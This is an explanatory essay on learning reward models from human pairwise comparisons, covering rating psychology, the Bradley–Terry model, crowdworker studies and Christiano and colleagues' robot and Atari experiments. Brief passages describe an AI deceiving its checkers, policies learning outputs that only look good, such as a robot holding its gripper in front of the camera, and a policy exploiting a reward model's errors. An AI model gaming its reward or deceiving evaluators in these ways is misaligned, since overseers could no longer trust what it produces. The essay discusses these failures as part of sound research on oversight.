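The stocking and jam studies produced opposite results about the quality of lay judgement. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* offers a way to tell such cases apart, concluding that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn it. Most adults have had decades of practice at noticing when a sentence is confusing or a reply is rude, and other people's reactions have corrected them, but few have ever found out whether a plausible answer about drug interactions was true.

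Two cases in the MIT Press Reader fit this explanation. In the first, people watched ten-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated qualities such as confidence and enthusiasm. Their ratings correlated above 0.70 with assessments by students who had spent a whole semester with those teachers. In the second, the psychologist John Gottman's team uses videos of couples talking to predict whether their marriages will last. The writer Malcolm Gladwell tried to make the same predictions from some of Gottman's videos and did no better than chance. Gottman's method depends on careful inspection by people who know what to look for.

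The strangers who rated the teachers were predicting other people's impressions, which lay people are well placed to do because their own impressions are probably similar. Gladwell's attempt is an anecdote about one person, but he was predicting an outcome that could not be determined from anyone's impression. Judging which chatbot reply is friendlier is like the strangers' task, while judging which reply gives the safer dose is closer to Gladwell's.

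### The dispute over evaluation and generation

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued at length about whether evaluating work is easier than producing it. They care because people may have to check the work of systems more capable than themselves.

Part of the slogan's appeal comes from computer science. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Critics reply that this shows checking is easier than solving only for problems chosen because they are easy to check. They give the example of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

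Defenders of the slogan reply that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that people can tell software is useful to them without being able to write it. They regard the halting example as a puzzle about borderline cases, and compare it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone can meet that requirement easily by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a ruling on what "tall" means, but the person checking can ask for a taller pile instead. They can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

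Asking for a taller pile works less well when the person who made the pile is trying to deceive the checker, who has to worry about every trick because any one that works is enough. Critics add that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Defenders respond that hardly anyone would feel competent to write a paper either if including an error carried the same penalty.

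The defenders' best argument about software is that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. One defender looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious programs and found that lay people could quickly recognise the tricks when shown them. This supports having other AI systems help raters. But confirming one hole is easier than confirming that there are none, and a checker who fixes each reported hole still doesn't know how many remain. The critics also note that a trick nobody can recognise would not appear in any list of examples.

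In RLHF, raters do the equivalent of asking for a taller pile when they prefer the output whose quality is easier to see. Over many comparisons, this should push the policy towards outputs that people can judge. It could also push it towards outputs that only look good, as happened with the robot that held its gripper in front of the camera.

Judging a single case can be easy even when no rule covers every case. For example, no general procedure can determine for every program whether it halts, but anyone who reads a little code can see that a one-line program that prints "hello" does. Some individual programs are still too hard for people to judge. A program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic halts only if one exists, and nobody can settle that by reading the code.

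Another objection is that most human goals aren't formal problems. Consider someone shopping for the fridge that will suit them best in the long run. If they could write down a function that scored every fridge, they could calculate the scores and pick the highest. But they have no such function, and a faster computer wouldn't supply one. Theorems about checking and solving apply only after someone has defined what counts as a solution, which for RLHF would mean that someone had already written the reward function. The theorems therefore have little bearing on premise 2, which concerns the stage before that.

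Recognition also has limits. A shopper may know immediately that one fridge is too small for the kitchen but be unable to tell which of two suitable ones will last longer. Similarly, a customer who orders an app from a programmer may be able to reject each version without ever learning what to ask for. If the programmer is helpful and honest, they may still end up with an app that suits the customer. If not, the customer may accept an app with faults that only a programmer would notice.

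### Tasks that fit the premise

Premise 2 holds when raters can perceive what matters in an output but nobody has managed to write down the trade-offs involved. The goldfish poems, the tone of a reply and the look of a backflip all meet both conditions. According to *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, intuitive responses risk bias, while deliberate analysis risks errors that become more likely as the analysis gets more complicated. On that account, comparisons by non-experts suit tasks where the formula would be complicated and people's immediate reactions are mostly sound.

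Judging an output is not easier than stating the rule when the rule is simple, as it is for sums and Sudoku. Human raters can judge these tasks, but they save the designer no work. Judging is also not easier when raters can't perceive the quality that matters, however simple the rule. The clearest example is code with a subtle flaw, where stating what the code should do is easier than judging whether it does it.

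Binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, works by checking the middle item and then discarding the half of the list that can't contain the target. Many programmers calculate the middle position like this:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

The line looks correct and nearly always works, but it can fail on a list of more than about a billion items. An ordinary whole number in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. On a list that long, `low + high` can pass this limit and wrap round to a negative number, which crashes the search. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that the bug had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The requirement takes one sentence to state: find the item if it is in the list, however long the list is. A lay rater could test the program on a million names and never see it fail.

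## Why comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one

A lay rater asked to score that search program out of 10 would have to decide what a 7 means before giving one. Premise 3, that comparing is easier and more consistent than scoring, is largely about this extra decision.

Raters use scales differently. One might give most answers an 8 and very bad ones a 5, while another starts at 5 and rarely goes above 7. A 6 is then a low score from the first rater but a fairly high one from the second. One rater's scale can also shift during a session, so that an average answer gets an 8 after twenty poor ones but a 5 after twenty good ones. Raters don't need a scale to compare two answers, so a harsh rater and a generous one can prefer the same answer.

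Developers can correct for a rater's consistent harshness by subtracting that rater's average score, provided that each rater has scored enough outputs and the sets they scored are similar in overall quality. Drift is harder to correct because developers rarely know when it happened or how large it was.

### Thurstone's hidden qualities

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone gave comparisons a mathematical form that researchers still use. He supposed that each specimen, such as a piece of handwriting, has a quality on a hidden scale. Someone who looks at it perceives that quality with an error that changes from one occasion to the next, and picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If two specimens are close, the observer sometimes picks the worse one, and the frequency of those choices indicates how close they are:

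S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the hidden qualities, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the observer's perceptions of each specimen fluctuate. x₁₂ is the share of judgements in favour of the first specimen, converted to a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 76 per cent about 0.7 and 84 per cent about 1. RLHF usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with a very similar one.

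The remaining term, r, is the correlation between the two fluctuations in the same judgement. Thurstone noted that an observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens. This makes r positive and the square root smaller, so the same difference in quality produces more consistent judgements.

Suppose one poem is 1 unit better than another. The rater's perception of each poem varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater's mood adds variation with a standard deviation of 2. When the rater compares the poems, mood affects both equally and cancels out. The noise in their difference then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and the rater picks the better poem about 76 per cent of the time. If the rater scores the poems on different days, in unrelated moods, the standard deviation is √(1 + 1 + 4 + 4) = 3.16, and the better poem gets the higher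 score only about 62 per cent of the time.

These numbers are invented, and the real benefit could be much smaller. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a very good specimen makes the one beside it look worse. For complicated specimens such as handwriting, he thought it safe to set r to zero, which would mean shared moods hardly matter. Researchers therefore have to measure how much comparing helps.

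### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking website. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them either to compare items or to give each item a number.

The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups the same way. If a worker wrote that one circle filled 30 per cent of its box and the next filled 25 per cent, they counted that as picking the first circle as larger. They counted a tie as half an error. The taglines and search results had no right answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent on either measure.

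| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a product tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
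| Relevance of an image search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. But each group had only about 50 workers, and a rough calculation suggests that only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version, reported fewer errors for comparing on all seven tasks, with different error rates.

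Comparing had no advantage in rating taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. Workers disagreed almost as often as if they had chosen at random. They may not have made mistakes, since a tagline can appeal to one person and not to another. The result suggests that comparing helps more when people are trying to perceive the same thing than when their tastes differ.

A single comparison may take about as long as a single score, with most of the time saved coming from giving half as many answers. According to the 2014 version, workers who compared items saw the same questions as workers who scored them, but in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, a worker comparing ten photographs gave five answers in 31 seconds, or about 6 seconds per answer. A worker guessing ten ages took 70 seconds, or 7 seconds per answer.

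Lasting differences in harshness between workers can't explain the extra errors from scoring, because each converted comparison used two numbers from the same worker. Drift in a worker's standards probably can't explain much either, because the two questions came one after the other. Some of the errors may come from rounding, since a worker who writes 25 per cent for two circles may still be able to see which is larger. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by scoring each and subtracting. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test of whether direct comparisons differ from comparisons calculated from ratings, and found that they do. Shah and Balakrishnan worked on both papers, so this support isn't fully independent, and a difference alone doesn't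 establish which kind of judgement is better.

### Why more information can be worse

In the circle task, comparisons worked out from scores were wrong almost three times as often as direct comparisons. This is evidence that people don't compare outputs by scoring each one in their heads. If they did, a developer could ask for scores and work out the comparisons without losing anything. Scores would also contain more information, because a score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values while a comparison can take only two, and nobody can work out the scores from the winner.

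A comparison records which output is better but not by how much, so it must be less noisy than scoring to provide more information. Suppose the difference between two scores contains as much noise as a comparison. Recording only the winner then keeps about 64 per cent of the statistical information about the gap in quality when the outputs are nearly equal, and about 22 per cent when the better output wins 95 per cent of the time. For close pairs, comparison is therefore more informative if the variance of its noise is less than about 64 per cent of the variance of the noise in the score difference.

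Shah and colleagues proved a more general result for large sets of items in which every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Comparison gives better estimates if it is sufficiently less noisy than scoring. How much less noisy it must be doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements, so if scoring is better for a task, collecting more data won't change that. For some range of noise levels, their bounds don't determine which method is better. In the 2014 version, they recommend finding out with a small trial in which people both compare and score a few items whose true values the researchers already know.

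For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers, estimated a value for each item, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average squared error, on a scale where the largest true value is 1. It also gives the share of pairs that the estimates put in the right order, calculated from the rank correlations they reported.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Pairs in order, comparing | Pairs in order, scoring |
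|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |

Comparing items instead of scoring them halved the error for distances and made no real difference for spelling, although it produced a better order on all three tasks. The distance result is odd because individual workers' scores put about 80 per cent of consecutive pairs in the right order, yet pooling five workers' scores reduced this to 54 per cent. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages. But the 2014 version of the paper gave an error rate of 46 per cent for individual scores, which would fit the pooled result much better, so the halved error may be less reliable than it looks.

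### Marking mathematics without understanding it

Some schools and universities mark students' work by a method called "comparative judgement". Judges see two pieces of work and say which is better, and software turns many of these verdicts into a score for each piece. Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), used it to test first-year mathematics students' understanding of calculus. The students had 15 minutes and one side of paper to explain the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function. Judges received no marking criteria and only had to say which student had shown the better conceptual understanding.

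The students themselves were one group of judges. The experts were lecturers and mathematics postgraduates, and the novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. Each group's judgments produced a ranking of the same 168 answers.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One half of the experts with the other half | 0.86 |
| One half of the students with the other half | 0.72 |
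| Students with experts | 0.77 |
| Novices with experts | 0.64 |

If the underlying scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that novices, who couldn't have answered the question themselves, put about 72 per cent of pairs in the same order as the experts did. The two halves of the expert group agreed with each other on 83 per cent.

The novices seem to have judged the answers by their presentation. In interviews, they justified their choices by layout and diagrams, and one said, "I don't really understand the maths of it". Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a crude measure of length, and it correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings. Students who understood the calculus evidently tended to write more, so preferring longer answers gave fairly good results. It would no longer do so if students learned that length alone earned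 marks.

The novices were also very consistent. They scored 0.97 on the usual measure, where 1 is perfect, while the two halves of the expert group scored 0.93 and 0.89. But *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) points out that assessors who simply counted the words in each answer would be consistent without being competent judges of quality. Comparing doesn't remove favouritism either. Because of a technical limitation, students sometimes saw their own work in a pair, and they chose it in all 29 cases.

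Jones and Alcock attribute the students' success to comparison, but none of their judges gave scores, so the study can't test that claim. Jones and Wheadon (2015) tried both methods in a later peer assessment exercise. Comparison produced acceptable reliability and validity, while judging each piece of work on its own did poorly on both. This supports premise 3 more directly than the tagline task, where workers judged short texts on their originality, clarity and relevance.

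Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that 10 comparisons per piece of work are generally enough for reliable scores. Since each comparison involves two pieces, 100 essays would need about 500 comparisons. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, had earlier analysed 49 assessments and also found that reliability depends on the number of comparisons. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, question the case for comparative judgement and point out that its use is spreading to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research.

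### Qualities that are easier to judge side by side

Raters can also learn something from a second output that they need to judge the first. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one dictionary, those who saw the smaller one tended to offer more. Most of them didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad.

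Hsee found the same pattern when 112 students set salaries for computer programmers. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had mediocre grades, while the other had written 10 and had excellent grades. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

| Candidate | Seen together | Seen alone |
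|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, mediocre grades | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, excellent grades | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what good grades looked like at their own university, but they needed to compare the two candidates to judge whether 70 programs was a lot. The completeness of a chatbot's answer may also be hard to judge without a comparison. A rater who sees one answer about a visa application can easily spot a typing error but may not notice that the answer leaves out a required document. A second answer that mentions the document makes the omission obvious.

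Comparing two options sometimes corrects a mistake people make when they judge each one alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dishes at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included all 24 pieces from the smaller one, so it should have been worth at least as much. When people saw both sets together, they valued the larger one more.

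In other cases it is unclear which judgement to trust. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people considered two settlements together, 75 per cent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal split higher. Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that such reversals don't by themselves establish that either way of judging is reliable. This matters for chatbots because users normally see one reply at a time, so a rater comparing two replies may reward a difference that no user would notice or care about.

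Scoring can also be improved. Hsee and colleagues argue that people can judge a number on its own if they know the best and worst possible values. A developer could help raters in a similar way by showing them examples of answers that deserve a 2, a 5 and a 9. A fair test of comparison against scoring would therefore include such examples.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is. A reply that corrects a dangerous dose and a reply that fixes a comma each count as one win. Pooling many judgments recovers some of this information, because raters are more likely to disagree when the gap is small. But if one reply wins every time, we can't tell from the data whether the gap is large or enormous.

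Even a win rate between those extremes can mislead. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C. People's perceptions of B fluctuate more than their perceptions of A, and their perceptions of C fluctuate the most. B beats A in 71 per cent of judgements, and C beats B equally often. But because the fluctuations differ, the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. A model that assumes equal noise for all three would treat the gaps as equal.

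A comparison can't show that both outputs are bad. If two replies recommend different but equally dangerous doses, one of them still wins. Thurstone's scale has an arbitrary zero, so a high value means only that raters tend to prefer that output to the others in the set. Developers can ask raters whether the winner is acceptable, or how much better it is, but then each rater has to decide what "acceptable" or "much better" means, just as they would have to interpret a scale when scoring a single output.

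Finally, comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters rank three replies, the first caring most about accuracy, the second about clarity and the third about brevity:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

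Each of the three pairs has a winner by two votes to one, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A model fitted to these votes would give all three replies the same score and predict an even split for every pair. Thurstone warned of a related difficulty in assuming a bell curve for a group "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against parts of a specimen. When raters want different things, the hidden quality that his model is meant to measure may not exist.

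## How a reward function is recovered from many comparisons

Developers usually fit a reward model as though each output had a single hidden level of quality that all raters perceive. Premise 4 holds if the fitted model predicts people's choices well enough on outputs that nobody has compared.

### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a reward model gives one reply the score r₁ and another the score r₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these scores into the chance that a rater will prefer the first reply:

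P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Christiano and colleagues compare the gap between the scores to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings, which predicts how often one player will beat the other. They assume that one answer in ten is random, which changes the predictions as follows.

| Gap in score | Chance of being preferred | Same, if one answer in ten is random |
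|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% |

Half of the random answers still pick the better reply by chance, so with a gap of 2, a rater picks the better reply 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 50 = 84 per cent of the time. The adjustment matters most for large gaps. Under the plain formula, a rater would pick the worse of two replies with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000 comparisons. People press the wrong key far more often than that, and without the adjustment each slip would be strong evidence that the gap was much smaller.

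To fit the reward model, software needs a measure of how badly its current scores predict the raters' choices. The usual measure for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(the choice the rater made)

If the model gave the rater's choice an 88 per cent chance, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose the other reply, which the model gave a 12 per cent chance, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

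Suppose 100 people compare the same two replies and 88 prefer the first. The scores settle at a gap of about 2, where the model gives the first reply a 0.88 chance of being preferred. At that gap, each of the 88 verdicts pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12, the chance the model gives to the opposite choice, and each of the other 12 pushes them together with a force of 0.88. The scores stop moving because 88 × 0.12 equals 12 × 0.88. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert derives the same loss for language models and calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

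The software trains a neural network to calculate scores from the outputs themselves, because a stored list of scores would not cover new replies. For chatbots, this network is usually a language model with an extra layer that produces one number after the model has processed the prompt and the reply. Because the score is calculated from the text, a rater's choice between two goldfish poems also changes the scores of similar poems.

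For a robot, the network scores each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses each clip's total. If both clips contain the same moment of standing still, its score cancels out, so the rater's verdict changes only the gap between the scores of the moments that differ. Raters judge only whole clips, but comparing many clips with different mixtures of moments can train the network to give higher scores to the moments people like.

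### What comparisons leave open

Since the formula uses only the gap between scores, comparisons can't determine where zero is. Chatbot raters normally compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant added to all its scores. A tax answer that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on, and by how the system trained with it behaves, instead of reading its scores as absolute values.

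The missing zero does little harm when a policy only has to choose among replies to one prompt, but it can do a lot of harm when a run can end early. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination will hurry. If the reward model adds 2 to each step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't be used to distinguish these two rewards, because both clips gain the same amount. Christiano and colleagues gave all robot runs the same length, which avoids the problem, although they did so because an early ending gives away information about the task.

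According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), fixing the zero determines all the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their judgments don't show how a poem scores relative to a recipe. A neural network can sometimes put both on one scale by using features that poems and recipes share, but according to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores based on features are also comparable only if similar training comparisons connect the items.

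More comparisons don't correct the error that comes from using the wrong formula for raters' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, training finds the closest predictions the formula allows. Which predictions are closest depends on which pairs the raters saw, so a model can be accurate on common pairs and poor on rare ones. In the paper's simulations, after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for raters who followed the formula and 6.6 points for raters who didn't.

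Pukdee and colleagues also tested how well reward models transfer to new kinds of output. They trained a separate simple model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested all four on general requests to a chatbot. The model trained on comparisons from the same source as the test picked the better reply 82 per cent of the time. Two models trained mostly on safety questions did so 74 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The "better" reply was the one that another reward model scored higher, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. Still, the models clearly learned something that applied to unfamiliar requests, though less when their training comparisons were about different subjects.

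### Contractors, robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested their reward models more rigorously, because training a policy on each one could expose its mistakes. They chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the system, and used it only to measure the results.

Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm received one or two sentences of instruction for each task. They then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs marked "can't tell". It also blacked out the score in the Atari games so that the reward model couldn't learn to read it.

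The researchers compared three versions of each policy: one trained on these human labels, one trained on "synthetic" labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward, and one trained directly on the hidden reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with about 700 labels nearly matched training on the hidden reward. Human labels were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as perfect synthetic labels, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to assign higher reward to movements that usually lead to success, which makes the goal easier to find.

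On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones. The researchers chose to put posture first. They told the contractors, who were lay raters, to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Standing up was a useful first step towards walking. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much.

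In some ways, the robot results look stronger than they are. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average five. One of the researchers labelled two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers had also removed a penalty for using the motors too hard, since nobody can see that in a video. The rewards to be recovered were simple formulas made of distances, positions, speeds and their squares. Seven hundred comparisons provide at most 700 bits of information, about as much as 88 characters of plain text, so they could hardly have described a complicated goal from scratch.

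The measurement was also unfair to the contractors because it counted every disagreement with the hidden reward as an error. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot clips, with the true reward shown above each clip as a tiebreaker. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other robot looked clumsy or took an indirect path. If the aim is to please people, a reward model that learned this preference would be better than the formula.

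The seven Atari games were harder and took about 5,500 human labels each. A contractor needs roughly five hours to provide that many labels. The researchers priced this work at $36, based on the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The clips that were compared add up to a little over five hours of play, while the policy practised for about 930 hours. The reward model therefore had to score more than 99 per cent of the play without a human judgement of it.

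Human labels mostly performed as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. The researchers list possible causes, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven work rates that led contractors to label too many clips from one stage of training.

On Enduro, a driving game, a policy trained on the contractors' judgments did better than one trained on the game's own score. Early in training, a policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy useful feedback much earlier. However, an older learning algorithm had reached about the same level using the score, so the contractors' judgments did not outperform every method of training on it.

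On Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. A policy trained on synthetic labels eventually did almost as well as one trained on the real score. The reward model could evidently learn the goal, so the human labels were the likelier weakness. A good game of Q*bert may be easy to recognise, but the contractors saw only 1.7-second clips, which the researchers suspect are confusing in this game. A rater who sees a character hop twice may not be able to tell whether the move was clever.

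### Labels from the wrong stage of training

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used synthetic labels for these tests, so human error did not affect the results.

The most revealing change was to collect all the labels at the start and none during training. On Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It returned the ball the same way over and over, in rallies that could go on forever. The early clips came from a policy that could barely hit the ball, so the reward model had learned that missing was bad but had little evidence about how to win. As Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, a policy that keeps exploring after the feedback stops will reach situations nobody has judged.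 If the reward model overestimates the reward in one of them, the policy will learn to return to it.

This seriously limits premise 4, because the test used perfect raters and thousands of labels. A reward model can accurately predict choices between outputs that people have compared and still be wrong about the outputs the policy produces after training on it. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new comparisons as the policy improved. They took the first 500 Atari comparisons from an untrained policy, then kept collecting at a gradually decreasing rate so that some labels always came from recent behaviour.

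Other changes had smaller or less consistent effects. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much less from single frames than from clips. Longer clips helped it more per clip but less per frame, and raters needed some time to understand even a short one. Fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than fitting it to true scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better. A program produced both the comparisons and the scores, so the advantage on the robot tasks had nothing to do with whether people find comparisons easier.

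### Who taught the robot to backflip

The paper states that the researchers themselves gave the feedback for all the new behaviours, including the backflip, the best-known result, which retellings often credit to a non-expert. In their announcement, Leike and colleagues included the backflip among the things a system could learn from as little as 30 minutes of a non-expert's feedback. The figures in the retellings are correct. OpenAI reported that the backflip took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The other new behaviours included a two-legged robot running on one leg, after 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car keeping level with other cars, after about 1,300.

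The experiment shows that 900 comparisons can specify a backflip without a handwritten reward, but because researchers made the comparisons, it doesn't show that a non-expert's would have been as good. They might have been, since most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, and contractors had managed with other robots. But the researchers knew how the algorithm used their answers. Early in training, when neither clip shows anything like a backflip, someone who understands the algorithm may know to choose the clip in which the robot at least leans backwards.

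The contractors' results are better evidence about lay raters, but they concern goals that someone had already written as a reward function. For goals without one, the paper's evidence comes from experts, and the researchers could judge success only by watching the videos.

### Pooling many raters

If the contractors' mistakes were random, collecting more labels should have reduced their effect. Suppose five raters judge the same pair independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better output. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

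10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four raters are right. The majority of five fairly unreliable raters is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time. If each rater has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than any one rater.

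| Each rater's chance of being right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

An average accuracy of 70 per cent doesn't guarantee the results in the first row. Suppose raters are right 80 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, perhaps because the worse reply in those pairs sounds more confident. Their average is still 70 per cent, but a majority of five is right only about 79 per cent of the time. The majority will end up wrong on that last quarter however many raters the developer adds. A developer who knows only the average can't tell this case from the one in the first row.

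In RLHF, the reward model can average out raters' random errors even when only one rater judges each pair, as long as the pairs have features in common. A developer with five raters can therefore show them five different pairs, which usually covers more kinds of output for the same money. However, this makes errors harder to find, because there is no second judgment of the same pair to compare.

### How many non-experts match one expert

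Real raters vary in accuracy and are not fully independent. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested how well pooling worked with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten non-expert labels for every item.

In the most detailed test, workers scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and also rated how positive or negative each headline was overall. Snow and colleagues measured how closely these scores matched the average scores from a group of experts, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

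| Quality scored | One expert | One non-expert | Ten non-experts, averaged | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | More than 10 |

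On average, it took four non-experts to match one expert. All 7,000 scores cost $2, so using four non-experts was extremely cheap. But the number needed ranged from two to more than ten, and someone planning a new task wouldn't know in advance how many it would take. The group of non-experts was also compared with only one expert. Experts make random errors too, so a panel of them would have been harder to match.

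Snow and colleagues then used the labels to train a simple program that predicted the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven qualities, one non-expert label per headline produced a better program than a single expert's labels did. They suggest this was because several workers contributed to each set of non-expert labels, so no one person's habits affected every headline. This result is the closest their study comes to premise 4, although the correlations were low for both groups, at 0.14 and 0.12 on average.

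Ten workers also did well on the other tasks. They put 94 per cent of pairs of events in the right order. When they judged which kind of president a text was about, the majority disagreed with the expert label in only one of 177 cases, and in that case the expert label was wrong. They were 90 per cent accurate in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which experts had agreed with one another 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

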